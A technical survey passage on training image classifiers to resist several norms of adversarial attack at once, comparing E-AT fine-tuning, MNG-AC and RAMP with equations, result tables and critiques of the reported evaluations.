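If the L∞ network has to be trained first, fine-tuning saves almost no computation compared with E-AT from random weights, and the results are nearly the same. Fine-tuning saves computation when someone else has already trained the network, or when one network is used to make several versions. A single L∞ model can be fine-tuned separately into L1, L2 and multi-norm versions, with a few more epochs for each.

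Free starting networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are easy to find. Croce and Hein published ResNet-18s robust in each of the three norms, and their code downloads other networks from RobustBench by name.

Starting from an ordinary network takes less time than these times suggest, despite its poor results after three epochs. On an A100, a faster card, Jiang and Singh measured six seconds per epoch of ordinary ResNet-18 training and 78 seconds per epoch of adversarial training. Eighty ordinary epochs followed by 15 of E-AT would take about 28 minutes, compared with 108 minutes for 80 epochs of L∞ training followed by three of E-AT. The shorter run takes about a quarter of the time but loses about two points of union accuracy and six to seven points of accuracy on unattacked images.

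Fine-tuning an existing network saves more time the larger the model is. An epoch of adversarial training on the WideResNet-70-16 took Croce and Hein about 6,100 seconds with the standard training set and more than 10,000 with the extra data. Three epochs with the extra data therefore take over eight hours, while 80 would take more than nine days. On an A100, Jiang and Singh took 3,486 seconds per epoch for the same network, or just under three hours for the whole fine-tuning run.

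On ImageNet, one epoch of E-AT took 4.3 hours for a ResNet-50 and 10.6 hours for a transformer on a single A100, so the complete recipe takes the same number of GPU hours. Croce and Hein's own figure is 13.5 hours per epoch, but they do not report how many GPUs they used. At that rate, a 50-epoch run from random weights would take four weeks.

Someone with a new dataset usually has no robust network for it and must either train one or adapt one from another dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examined this choice for image tasks with little training data. Robust pretraining was clearly best when resources for fine-tuning were limited, though its benefit grew little with larger architectures. Updating all of the network's weights worked best overall.

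## Learned noise generators: the MNG-AC method

Fine-tuning saves computation only when a suitable robust network already exists. SAT draws one norm per batch, so training from random weights takes little computation, but when Madaan and colleagues tested it, its union accuracy was well below that of the best compute-intensive baselines. They therefore added a small network that learns to add noise to the training images, and a loss that penalises the classifier for giving different predictions on different versions of the same image. Neither addition requires further attacks. They call the full method Meta Noise Generator with Adversarial Consistency (MNG-AC).

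### Noise that helps the classifier learn

Random noise often helps networks generalise. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training. MNG-AC instead learns what noise to add to each image, using a convolutional generator with only four layers and a shortcut from input to output. The generator takes an image and Gaussian random numbers as input, so the same image gets different noise each time.

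Rusak and colleagues had already trained a noise generator in 2020 to protect classifiers against common corruptions such as blur. Their generator learned adversarial noise, which makes the classifier fail. When Madaan and colleagues tested that method against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, its union accuracy was zero on all three datasets. The generator in MNG-AC instead learns noise that should make the classifier do better on adversarial images after a training step on the noisy ones.

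### One training iteration

Each batch begins as in SAT, with an attack in a randomly drawn norm, which gives the adversarial images x_adv. The generator then makes a noisy copy of each original image x, and a projection Π returns the copy to the ball that the attack used:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x + g_\phi(z,x)\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here g is the generator, φ its weights and z the random numbers. Next comes a temporary update of the classifier, an ordinary gradient step on the noisy images alone:

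$$\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta;\, x_{\text{aug}}, y)$$

where α is the learning rate and L is the average loss over the batch. The temporary weights θ̂ depend on the noise and therefore on φ. This makes it possible to compute how the loss on the adversarial images would change with φ, and to update the generator so as to lower that loss:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha\,\nabla_\phi L(\hat\theta;\, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

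A first-order approximation shows what kind of noise this favours:

$$L(\hat\theta; x_{\text{adv}}, y) \approx L(\theta; x_{\text{adv}}, y) - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; x_{\text{aug}}, y)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta; x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

Only the last term depends on the generator. The loss falls most when the gradients on the noisy and adversarial images point in the same direction, so a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other.

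MNG-AC then discards the temporary weights, makes new noisy images with the updated generator, and takes the real step from the original θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big[L(\theta; x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \beta\, L_{\text{ac}}\big]$$

The consistency loss L_ac is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the classifier's predicted class probabilities on the clean, adversarial and noisy images:

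$$L_{\text{ac}} = \tfrac13\Big(D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{clean}}\|M) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{adv}}\|M) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{aug}}\|M)\Big), \qquad M = \tfrac13\,(p_{\text{clean}}+p_{\text{adv}}+p_{\text{aug}})$$

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. L_ac is zero when all three predictions agree. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, 0.8 on the noisy one and 0.3 on the adversarial one. Then L_ac is 0.158. Madaan and colleagues set β to 12, so L_ac contributes 1.89 to the total loss, more than the 1.20 from the ordinary loss on the adversarial image.

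The temporary step trains on the noisy images with their labels, but the real step uses those images only in the consistency loss, which ignores labels. The generator therefore learns noise for a slightly different kind of update from the real one.

Updating the generator requires second derivatives because the update differentiates through the temporary step. However, this happens only once per batch, while the attack takes 10 steps in L2 or L∞ and 20 in L1. After training, the classifier works without the generator, so MNG-AC adds no computation when classifying an image.

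### The original results

Madaan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, on a machine with four GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. They used the usual radii for L2 and L∞ but only 2000/255, or about 7.8, for L1. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 86.8 | 44.9 | 55.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
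| L2 only | 89.4 | 28.8 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 28.6 | 3.7 |
| L1 only | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| AVG | 86.0 | 34.1 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 34.1 | 16.9 |
| MAX | 84.2 | 39.9 | 64.5 | 57.9 | 39.7 | 16.3 |
| MSD | 82.7 | 43.5 | 63.1 | 54.3 | 42.7 | 16.7 |
| SAT | 86.6 | 35.1 | 66.9 | 61.8 | 35.0 | 5.5 |
| MNG-AC | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 41.4 | 8.4 |

MNG-AC comes within 1.3 points of MSD's union accuracy in half the training time. Compared with SAT, it takes about 50% longer to train and gains 6.4 points of union accuracy, but loses 4.9 points of accuracy on unattacked images. Madaan and colleagues emphasise its average accuracy over the three norms, which is 57.2%, 3.1 points above MAX, the best of the three slow baselines. Most of that lead comes from L1, but union accuracy depends on L∞, where MSD is better.

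The comparison favours MNG-AC most on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers. MNG-AC and MSD have nearly the same union accuracy, 34.2% and 34.1%, but MNG-AC takes 11.9 hours instead of 23.7 and labels 92.6% of unattacked images correctly instead of 81.8%. Some of MSD's low accuracy may come from difficult tuning, because MSD and MAX were sensitive to the learning rate on SVHN, and Madaan and colleagues had to lower its maximum from 0.21 to 0.01 for both.

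MNG-AC loses its advantage on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. Its union accuracy is 28.1% after 13.2 hours of training, compared with 29.8% for MAX and 29.4% for MSD. Training a ResNet-50 against L∞ alone also gives 29.4%, in only 4.3 hours. The appendix lists a union accuracy of 19.8% for this L∞ network, but 29.4% fits better with its accuracies in the separate norms, the lowest of which is 29.6%. The L1 radius was again 7.8, although these images have four times as many values as those in CIFAR-10. At such a small radius, L∞ training already covers most of the changes an L1 attacker can make, so a multi-norm method can add little.

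Like SAT, MNG-AC also works with further attacks or more data with moderate computation. Madaan and colleagues added an attack that rotates and shifts the image. Accuracy under that attack rose from 52.4% to 68.9% on CIFAR-10, with similar accuracy in the three norms, and training time fell from 8.4 hours to 6.0. Separately, they added the extra images from Carmon and colleagues, which raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47.2% but increased training time to 78.5 hours. Nearly all of that increase came from the data, since L∞ training on the same images took 73.5 hours.

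### How much the generator contributes

To separate the effects of the two additions, Madaan and colleagues first added the consistency loss to SAT with plain Gaussian noise, then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from the learned generator.

| Training | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: union | CIFAR-10: hours | SVHN: no attack | SVHN: union | SVHN: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 86.6 | 35.0 | 5.5 | 92.3 | 26.2 | 7.6 |
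| SAT, consistency loss, Gaussian noise | 80.3 | 40.6 | 6.8 | 92.2 | 31.1 | 8.7 |
| SAT, consistency loss, learned noise | 81.7 | 41.4 | 8.4 | 92.6 | 34.2 | 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the consistency loss with Gaussian noise accounts for 5.6 of the 6.4 points gained. The learned generator adds 0.8 points, about as much as results vary between runs, and increases training time by almost a quarter. It also recovers 1.4 points of accuracy on unattacked images. On SVHN, the generator adds 3.1 points, more than the variation between runs, and increases training time by 37%.

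The generator has a larger effect on L1 accuracy, which rises with learned noise from 65.2% to 71.3% on SVHN and from 62.0% to about 65% on CIFAR-10. But accuracy is lowest against L∞ attacks on both datasets, so the improvement in L1 adds little to union accuracy.

The ablation doesn't show whether noise is necessary, because Madaan and colleagues did not test a consistency loss that compares only the clean and adversarial predictions. They found that raising the weight β of their consistency loss increased union accuracy by about five points and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about three. Similar losses also trade some ordinary accuracy for robustness in single-norm training.

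### The comparison with a stronger SAT

When Croce and Hein retrained these methods for their 2022 paper, the ranking of SAT and MNG-AC reversed. They used the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture and 30 epochs, but raised the L1 radius to the usual 12.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 80.5 | 45.9 | 66.7 | 55.9 | 45.7 | 925 |
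| MNG-AC | 81.3 | 43.5 | 66.9 | 57.6 | 43.3 | 1,500 |
| MSD | 80.6 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 46.9 | 1,554 |

SAT now beats MNG-AC by 2.4 points in union accuracy and takes 38% less time. MNG-AC still does slightly better against L1 attacks and on unattacked images. MSD took twice as long as MNG-AC in the original experiments but takes only 4% longer here.

Despite the larger L1 radius, MNG-AC's union accuracy is about two points higher than in the original paper, and SAT's is almost eleven points higher. The main reason for the uneven gains is probably that Croce and Hein trained the two methods differently. They ran MNG-AC with its original code, changing only the L1 radius and the corresponding step size. For SAT they used APGD and a version of TRADES, a loss that also compares predictions on clean and attacked images. Their SAT therefore already had a consistency loss, although one without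 noisy images.

In the original ablation, adding a consistency loss accounted for most of MNG-AC's lead over SAT, which helps explain why the lead disappears once SAT has a similar loss and a better attack. Croce and Hein also trained SAT with the standard loss on the smaller ResNet-18 and reached 40.4%, whereas Madaan and colleagues had measured only 35.0% on the larger network. Madaan and colleagues' SAT baseline was evidently weak for reasons beyond the missing consistency loss, perhaps including the attack and the length of training.

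The reversal is good evidence that other methods can match MNG-AC's union accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the learned generator, because Croce and Hein changed the loss and the attack for SAT but not for MNG-AC. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would add the generator to Croce and Hein's SAT setup, with APGD and the TRADES loss.

### An L1 network with no L2 robustness

In the original CIFAR-10 results, the network trained on L1 alone has 80.7% accuracy against L1 attacks and 0% against L2 attacks. These two figures are hard to reconcile. An L2 attack with a radius of 128/255 that changes at most 244 of the 3,072 values stays within the L1 radius of 7.8, because the L1 norm of a change is at most its L2 norm times the square root of the number of values changed. A network that withstood nearly all L1 attacks should therefore withstand many L2 attacks. When Croce and Hein trained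 the same architecture on L1 with APGD, it kept 65.1% accuracy against L2 attacks and 30.7% against L∞ attacks.

The separate attack results suggest that the 80.7% figure is wrong. Madaan and colleagues measured L1 robustness mainly with three attacks. SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's L1 form of PGD, changes a fixed share of the values at each step. EAD searches for perturbations with a small combined L1 and L2 size. The salt-and-pepper attack turns random pixels black or white and uses no gradients.

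| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | L1 PGD | EAD | Salt-and-pepper | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 93.3 | 93.9 | 87.1 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| MSD | 82.7 | 54.4 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 54.3 |
| MNG-AC | 81.7 | 65.4 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 65.4 |

PGD is by far the strongest attack on the MSD and MNG-AC networks, but the L1 network is slightly more accurate under PGD than without an attack. The crude salt-and-pepper attack lowers the L1 network's accuracy the most and determines the reported 80.7%. The same pattern appears on SVHN, where the L1 network has 92.4% accuracy on unattacked images, 97.5% under PGD and 0% under L2 attacks.

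Catastrophic overfitting is the likely explanation. Croce and Hein reproduced it in their 2021 work on L1 attacks by training a CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of SLIDE. After about 4,000 training iterations, the network's accuracy under a stronger L1 attack suddenly fell to nearly zero, although it still withstood the SLIDE attack used in training. Madaan and colleagues' published code builds partly on that of Maini and colleagues, whose own L1 network had lost almost all its accuracy under stronger attacks. Testing Madaan and colleagues' L1 network with L1-APGD would settle whether catastrophic overfitting is the cause. Their L1 network for Tiny-ImageNet shows no such collapse, with 44.6% accuracy under L1 attacks and 41.9% under L2 attacks.

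### The L1 robustness of MNG-AC itself

The released MNG-AC network for CIFAR-10 does not have the same problem, although MNG-AC trains on similar L1 attacks in a third of its batches. In Croce and Hein's 2021 tests with the L1 version of AutoAttack, the network kept 60.6% accuracy at a radius of 8 and 51.9% at 12.

These figures are still lower than the original ones. Madaan and colleagues measured 65.4% at a radius of 7.8, almost five points above the AutoAttack result at 8. The small increase in radius accounts for only about a third of a point, judging by how quickly accuracy falls between 8 and 12. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the stronger attack, though Croce and Hein used only 1,000 test images. An attack's settings can also matter a lot. Accuracy under EAD was 79.3% in the original evaluation but 62.6% in Croce and Hein's, where the attack ran for up to 9,000 iterations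 per image.

The 51.9% at a radius of 12 is lower than the 55.0% reported in an earlier version of the MNG-AC paper. That version listed the smaller radius, but its authors confirmed to Croce and Hein that the 55.0% was for a radius of 12. Two networks trained by Maini and colleagues dropped further under the same test, AVG from a reported 54.0% to 46.8% and MSD from 53.0% to 46.5%.

The original union accuracy of 41.4% should be more reliable than the L1 result. It equals MNG-AC's L∞ accuracy, which Madaan and colleagues measured with AutoAttack, so a better L1 attack would lower it only by succeeding on images where the L∞ attack failed.

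Croce and Hein also compared MNG-AC with their own ResNet-18, a much smaller network trained on L1 alone. Its accuracy at an L1 radius of 12 is 60.3%, over eight points higher than MNG-AC's. In the published version of their paper, Madaan and colleagues call this comparison unfair because MNG-AC must give up some L1 robustness to withstand L2 and L∞ attacks too. The 2022 results support this point. On the same architecture, training on L1 alone gives 61.6% in L1 and only 30.7% in the union, while MNG-AC gives 57.6% and 43.3%. But the trade-off cannot explain why the same MNG-AC network showed less L1 robustness under a stronger attack than Madaan and colleagues had reported.

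## RAMP: pairing L1 and L∞ predictions and mixing in ordinary training

RAMP, which Jiang and Singh published in 2024, penalises a classifier for giving different predictions on two attacked versions of an image, one in L1 and one in L∞. MNG-AC applies a similar penalty to clean, noisy and attacked versions. When training starts from random weights, RAMP also mixes in weight updates from ordinary training on unattacked images. RAMP runs two attacks on every batch, so an epoch takes about twice as long as with E-AT.

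### L∞ robustness after one epoch

The idea came from the first epoch of fine-tuning an L∞-robust ResNet-18. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the model with L1 training, E-AT or RAMP, then measured its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images after that epoch. L1 training and E-AT both caused large drops in L∞ accuracy. RAMP preserved more of it, and kept 14% more union robustness than E-AT and 28% more than L1 training.

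The damage in the first epoch is greater than the lasting damage, because the learning rate is highest then. After all three epochs, RAMP has 45.5% accuracy against L∞ attacks on test images, and E-AT has 44.3%. Union accuracy is 42.9% for RAMP and 42.2% for E-AT.

Jiang and Singh describe the loss of robustness as a distribution shift. L1 attacks turn the training images into one new dataset and L∞ attacks turn them into a very different one, so a network that adapts to the first gets worse on the second. They conclude that training should focus on images the network already labels correctly under attack in its original norm, and teach it to label them correctly under the new attack too.

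### The pairing loss

Call the original norm q and the new norm r. For an L∞-robust starting network, q is L∞ and r is L1. Each batch goes as follows:

1. Attack every image twice with APGD, once in each norm.
2. Select the images that the network still labels correctly under the attack in norm q.
3. For those images, measure how far the prediction under the r attack is from the prediction under the q attack.
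4. For every image in the batch, take the higher of the two ordinary classification losses.
5. Update the weights on a weighted sum of the results of steps 3 and 4.

Step 3 uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If N is the batch size, C the set of selected images, n_c their number and p the predicted class probabilities, the loss is

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_j p_{q,ij}\,\log\frac{p_{q,ij}}{p_{r,ij}}, \qquad L_{\max} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(L_{q,i},\,L_{r,i}\big)$$

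$$L = L_{\max} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

where L_{q,i} and L_{r,i} are the classification losses on image i under the two attacks. The weight λ is 0.5 for fine-tuning and usually 2 for full training.

Take a photograph of a cat and three possible labels: cat, dog and other. Suppose the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the L∞ attack, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 under the L1 attack. The L∞ prediction is correct, so the image counts towards the KL term:

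$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.2}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.405$$

The classification loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 under the L∞ attack and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 under the L1 attack, so L_max is 1.609. With λ = 0.5, the total is 1.609 + 0.5 × 0.405 = 1.812. If the network had also misclassified the cat as a dog under the L∞ attack, RAMP would have left the image out of the KL term, since pulling one wrong prediction towards another wouldn't help.

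If the L∞ prediction stays fixed, the KL term works like a classification loss with a softer label. The two terms together pull the L1 prediction towards a weighted average of the true label and the L∞ prediction. In the example, the target probability for "cat" is (1 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5 = 0.87 instead of 1, and with λ = 5 it would be 0.67. But the formula doesn't fix the L∞ prediction, so the KL term can also shrink because the network becomes less confident under the L∞ attack.

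L_max averages over the whole batch, but L_KL averages only over the images that survive the L∞ attack. When half of the batch survives, each surviving image therefore has twice as much weight in L_KL as in L_max.

Kannan and colleagues introduced logit pairing in 2018 to match predictions on clean and attacked images. Logits are the raw class scores, although RAMP compares the probabilities computed from them. The other term, L_max, is MAX with two norms instead of three. The cleanest test of the pairing would therefore compare RAMP with two-norm MAX, which is RAMP with λ = 0, but the smallest value of λ that Jiang and Singh list in their tests is 0.1.

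### Which two norms to pair

Jiang and Singh test single-norm models, each in its own norm, and pair the two norms with the lowest accuracies. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, single-norm ResNet-18s are least accurate in L∞ and L1, so those two form the pair. This comparison requires no extra training when such models already exist. At unusual radii, training three of them from random weights would take more computation than training with RAMP.

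Jiang and Singh explain the choice of L1 and L∞ partly by the attacks' "larger and most distinct search areas". If size means volume, however, the L1 ball is the smallest of the three. For images of d values, the volumes are

$$V_1 = \frac{(2\varepsilon_1)^d}{d!}, \qquad V_2 = \frac{\pi^{d/2}\,\varepsilon_2^{\,d}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}, \qquad V_\infty = (2\varepsilon_\infty)^d$$

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. These numbers are far too small to compare directly, so the table shows the side of a cube with the same volume, V^(1/d).

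| Dataset | L1 ball | L2 ball | L∞ ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.021 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| ImageNet | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.031 |

The L2 ball is larger than the L1 ball on both datasets, by a factor of roughly 10^750 on CIFAR-10. Pairing the two largest balls would therefore mean training on L∞ and L2 and dropping L1, the norm in which L∞-robust networks are weakest.

Volume is a poor guide because an L1 ball in thousands of dimensions has long, thin spikes that contain almost none of its volume. The most damaging L1 perturbations change only some of the values, and together these perturbations have zero volume.

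The convex hull is a better guide, and it supports the pair that Jiang and Singh use. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the hull of the L1 and L∞ balls contains the L2 ball, but no other pair has a hull that contains the third ball. When ε∞ is only 2/255, the accuracy rule picks L1 and L2, which is also consistent with the geometry. The longest perturbation in the L∞ ball then has an L2 length of (2/255) × √3072 = 0.43, which is less than the L2 radius of 0.5, so the L2 ball contains the L∞ ball.

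### Mixing in ordinary training

RAMP's second component addresses the loss of accuracy on unattacked images that adversarial training causes. Jiang and Singh found that 50 epochs of ordinary training before L∞ adversarial training improved accuracy on both attacked and unattacked images. Croce and Hein's ordinarily trained network did badly after three epochs of E-AT, but Jiang and Singh's adversarial phase was much longer.

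To use ordinary training throughout, Jiang and Singh adapted a technique called gradient projection, which Jiang had earlier helped develop for combining updates from different data sources. Despite its name, RAMP's version combines the weight changes from whole epochs:

1. Make two copies of the current network, with weights θ.
2. Train one copy for an epoch on unattacked images and the other for an epoch on attacked images.
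3. Subtract θ from each result to get the ordinary update u_n and the adversarial update u_a.
4. In each layer, compute the cosine of the angle between the two updates.
5. Multiply the layer's ordinary update by the cosine if it is positive, and discard the update otherwise.
6. Mix what remains with the adversarial update.

For layer l, this gives

$$P^l = \max\big(0,\cos(u_n^l,u_a^l)\big)\,u_n^l, \qquad \theta^l \leftarrow \theta^l + \beta P^l + (1-\beta)\,u_a^l$$

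with β = 0.5. Suppose a layer has two weights, the adversarial update is (1, 0) and the ordinary update is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.6, so P is (0.36, 0.48) and the layer moves by half of (1, 0) plus half of (0.36, 0.48), or (0.68, 0.24).

If the two updates point in opposite directions, RAMP drops the ordinary one and moves the layer by half of the adversarial update. This puts the new weights midway between the old weights and the adversarially trained ones. Averaging weights like this may improve robustness by itself. Jiang and Singh compare gradient projection with standard adversarial training, which takes the full step, so some of gradient projection's benefit could come from the averaging.

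The benefit is modest when training against L∞ alone. Gradient projection raised a ResNet-18's L∞ accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 48.3% and its accuracy on unattacked images from 84.2% to 84.5%. With 40 epochs of ordinary training beforehand, accuracy on unattacked images rose to 84.9% and L∞ accuracy stayed at 48.3%. The method adds little computation, since the ordinary epoch takes less than a tenth as long as an adversarial one and the projection takes 0.04 seconds.

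RAMP uses gradient projection only in full training. The paper's fine-tuning algorithm uses the pairing loss alone, and Jiang and Singh set β only for training from random weights.

### The theory of gradient projection

Jiang and Singh also give a theoretical argument for the projection. Let g_a be the gradient of the adversarial loss over unlimited data, ĝ_a its estimate from the training set, and ĝ_n the gradient from ordinary training. The closer an update is to g_a, the better it should improve robustness on new images. For very large networks, their Theorem 4.5 approximates how much gradient projection reduces the expected squared error:

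$$\Delta_{AT}^2-\Delta_{GP}^2 \approx \beta(2-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\|g_a-\hat g_a\|^2 - \beta^2\bar\tau^2\,\|g_a-\hat g_n\|^2$$

The first term is the gain from relying less on a noisy estimate. The second is the penalty for moving towards ordinary training, which depends on τ̄, an average sine of the angle between ĝ_n and g_a − ĝ_n. Jiang and Singh estimated all these quantities while training a ResNet-18. The last column divides the reduction by the error of standard adversarial training.

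| Epoch | Error of ĝ_a | Squared distance from g_a to ĝ_n | Reduction in error | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 55% |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 42% |
| 20 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 54% |
| 60 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 49% |

The reduction is always positive and equals about half of the error. The estimates also support the choice of β, since maximising the formula with the measured values gives β between 0.43 and 0.57.

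But the error was already tiny. At epoch 5, the squared distance between g_a and the ordinary gradient is about 15,000 times the error in the adversarial gradient. Another theorem in the paper guarantees that one step lowers the adversarial loss by at least an amount proportional to ‖g_a‖² minus the squared error. Unless ‖g_a‖² is also tiny, halving the error hardly changes that guarantee, and it is hard to see how it could raise robust accuracy by almost a point.

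The projection in the proof also differs slightly from the one in the algorithm. In the appendix, the component taken from ordinary training points along ĝ_n, but its length is proportional to that of the adversarial gradient, rather than that of the ordinary update as in the algorithm. The two agree only when the updates have the same length. If the ordinary update in the earlier example were three times as long, (1.8, 2.4), the algorithm would keep (1.08, 1.44), while the appendix version would still keep (0.36, 0.48). The proof also treats all the weights as one vector and considers single gradients, while the algorithm works layer by layer on the combined effect of hundreds of steps.

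A more serious problem is that the convergence proof assumes the network's loss on freshly attacked images is no higher than its loss on images attacked one step earlier. The fresh attack searches for the perturbations that maximize the loss under the current weights, so an exact attack would give a loss at least as high as the old one. This is the reverse of what the proof assumes, so the case for gradient projection rests on the experiments.

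### Fine-tuning large networks

The table compares E-AT and RAMP on L∞-robust networks, using the full test sets and AutoAttack. Fine-tuning lasted three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. An asterisk again marks extra data.

| Network | No attack: E-AT | No attack: RAMP | L∞: E-AT | L∞: RAMP | L1: E-AT | L1: RAMP | Union: E-AT | Union: RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
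| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-20 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 50.4 | 45.1 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10* (Carmon) | 89.3 | 89.2 | 51.8 | 55.9 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10* (Gowal) | 89.8 | 89.4 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16* (Gowal) | 89.6 | 90.6 | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.0 | 57.9 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2 | 55.6 | 26.9 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
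| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 68.4 | 66.0 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 23.4 | 29.1 |

RAMP has the higher union accuracy on all seven networks, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. It is less accurate on unattacked images for every network except the WideResNet-70-16, though the difference is at most one point on CIFAR-10.

The effect of pairing is clearest on the WideResNet-70-16, where RAMP and E-AT have nearly the same L∞ and L1 accuracies but RAMP's union accuracy is 1.7 points higher. The sets of images that the network classifies correctly under each attack overlap more with RAMP. On all five CIFAR-10 networks, the gap between union accuracy and accuracy in the weaker norm is smaller with RAMP than with E-AT.

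The gains on ImageNet have a different source. XCiT-S gains 6.2 points in L1 and loses 2.4 points in L∞ and in accuracy on unattacked images. L1 is the hardest norm on ImageNet, so L_max selects the L1 attack for most images, while E-AT uses L∞ attacks in roughly half its batches. RAMP's lead over E-AT on ImageNet also depends on which E-AT result is the baseline. Jiang and Singh obtained lower union accuracy with E-AT than Croce and Hein had. RAMP's 20.9% on the ResNet-50 is slightly below the 21.7% that Croce and Hein originally reported for E-AT, which was measured with a different set of attacks.

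The CIFAR-10 results do not support Jiang and Singh's claim that RAMP helps more as networks get larger. The gain in union accuracy is 1.7 points on both the ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The largest CIFAR-10 gain, 4.8 points on the first WideResNet-28-10, calls for some caution because RAMP gives both WideResNet-28-10s the same accuracies, 55.9% in L∞ and 74.7% in L2, although the networks came from different research groups and differ by 2.6 points in L∞ after E-AT. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

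### Starting points and longer runs

The choice of starting network matters for RAMP as it does for E-AT. On the ResNet-18, three epochs of RAMP gave union accuracies of 42.9% from an L∞-robust network, 41.5% from an L1-robust one and 39.4% from an L2-robust one, compared with E-AT averages of 42.2%, 40.3% and 39.4%. RAMP had no advantage with the L2-robust network. The pairing loss is meant to carry robustness over from the original norm to a new one, but L2 was not part of the pair.

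Longer fine-tuning helps RAMP more than E-AT. The table shows results for the L∞-robust ResNet-18.

| Epochs | E-AT: no attack | E-AT: union | RAMP: no attack | RAMP: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 43.6 |
| 7 | 83.1 | 42.6 | 82.1 | 43.8 |
| 10 | 84.0 | 42.8 | 82.5 | 44.6 |
| 15 | 84.6 | 43.2 | 83.0 | 44.9 |

RAMP's union accuracy keeps rising through epoch 15, but E-AT remains 1.0 to 1.6 points more accurate on unattacked images throughout.

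### Full training and its baselines

In full training on CIFAR-10, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6% with a ResNet-18. Jiang and Singh took the results for the other methods from Croce and Hein's paper. All figures are averages over several runs.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
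| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |

(The E-AT row differs slightly from the results for error-weighted E-AT. It probably shows the version with a uniform draw, which has the same union accuracy.)

RAMP's 44.6% union accuracy requires λ = 5. At Jiang and Singh's usual setting of λ = 2, RAMP matches MAX's union accuracy and is 1.7 points more accurate on unattacked images, using two attacks per batch instead of MAX's three. RAMP's 0.6-point lead at λ = 5 is about as large as the variation between runs. Its results may be slightly understated, because Jiang and Singh tested with all of AutoAttack, while Croce and Hein used only its two APGD attacks.

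Gradient projection doesn't give full training an obvious advantage over fine-tuning. After 15 epochs of fine-tuning with the pairing loss alone, the L∞-robust ResNet-18 had 44.9% union accuracy and 83.0% accuracy on unattacked images. Both are higher than RAMP's results from random weights, although that network had already gone through adversarial training.

The comparison is less favourable to RAMP on the WideResNet-28-10, which Jiang and Singh trained for 30 epochs. RAMP reached 44.6% with the standard loss and 45.8% with the TRADES loss. Their own E-AT run with TRADES reached 44.0%, but Croce and Hein had reported 46.4%, more than either RAMP run. The code for Croce and Hein's WideResNet experiments was not public, so Jiang and Singh reimplemented them.

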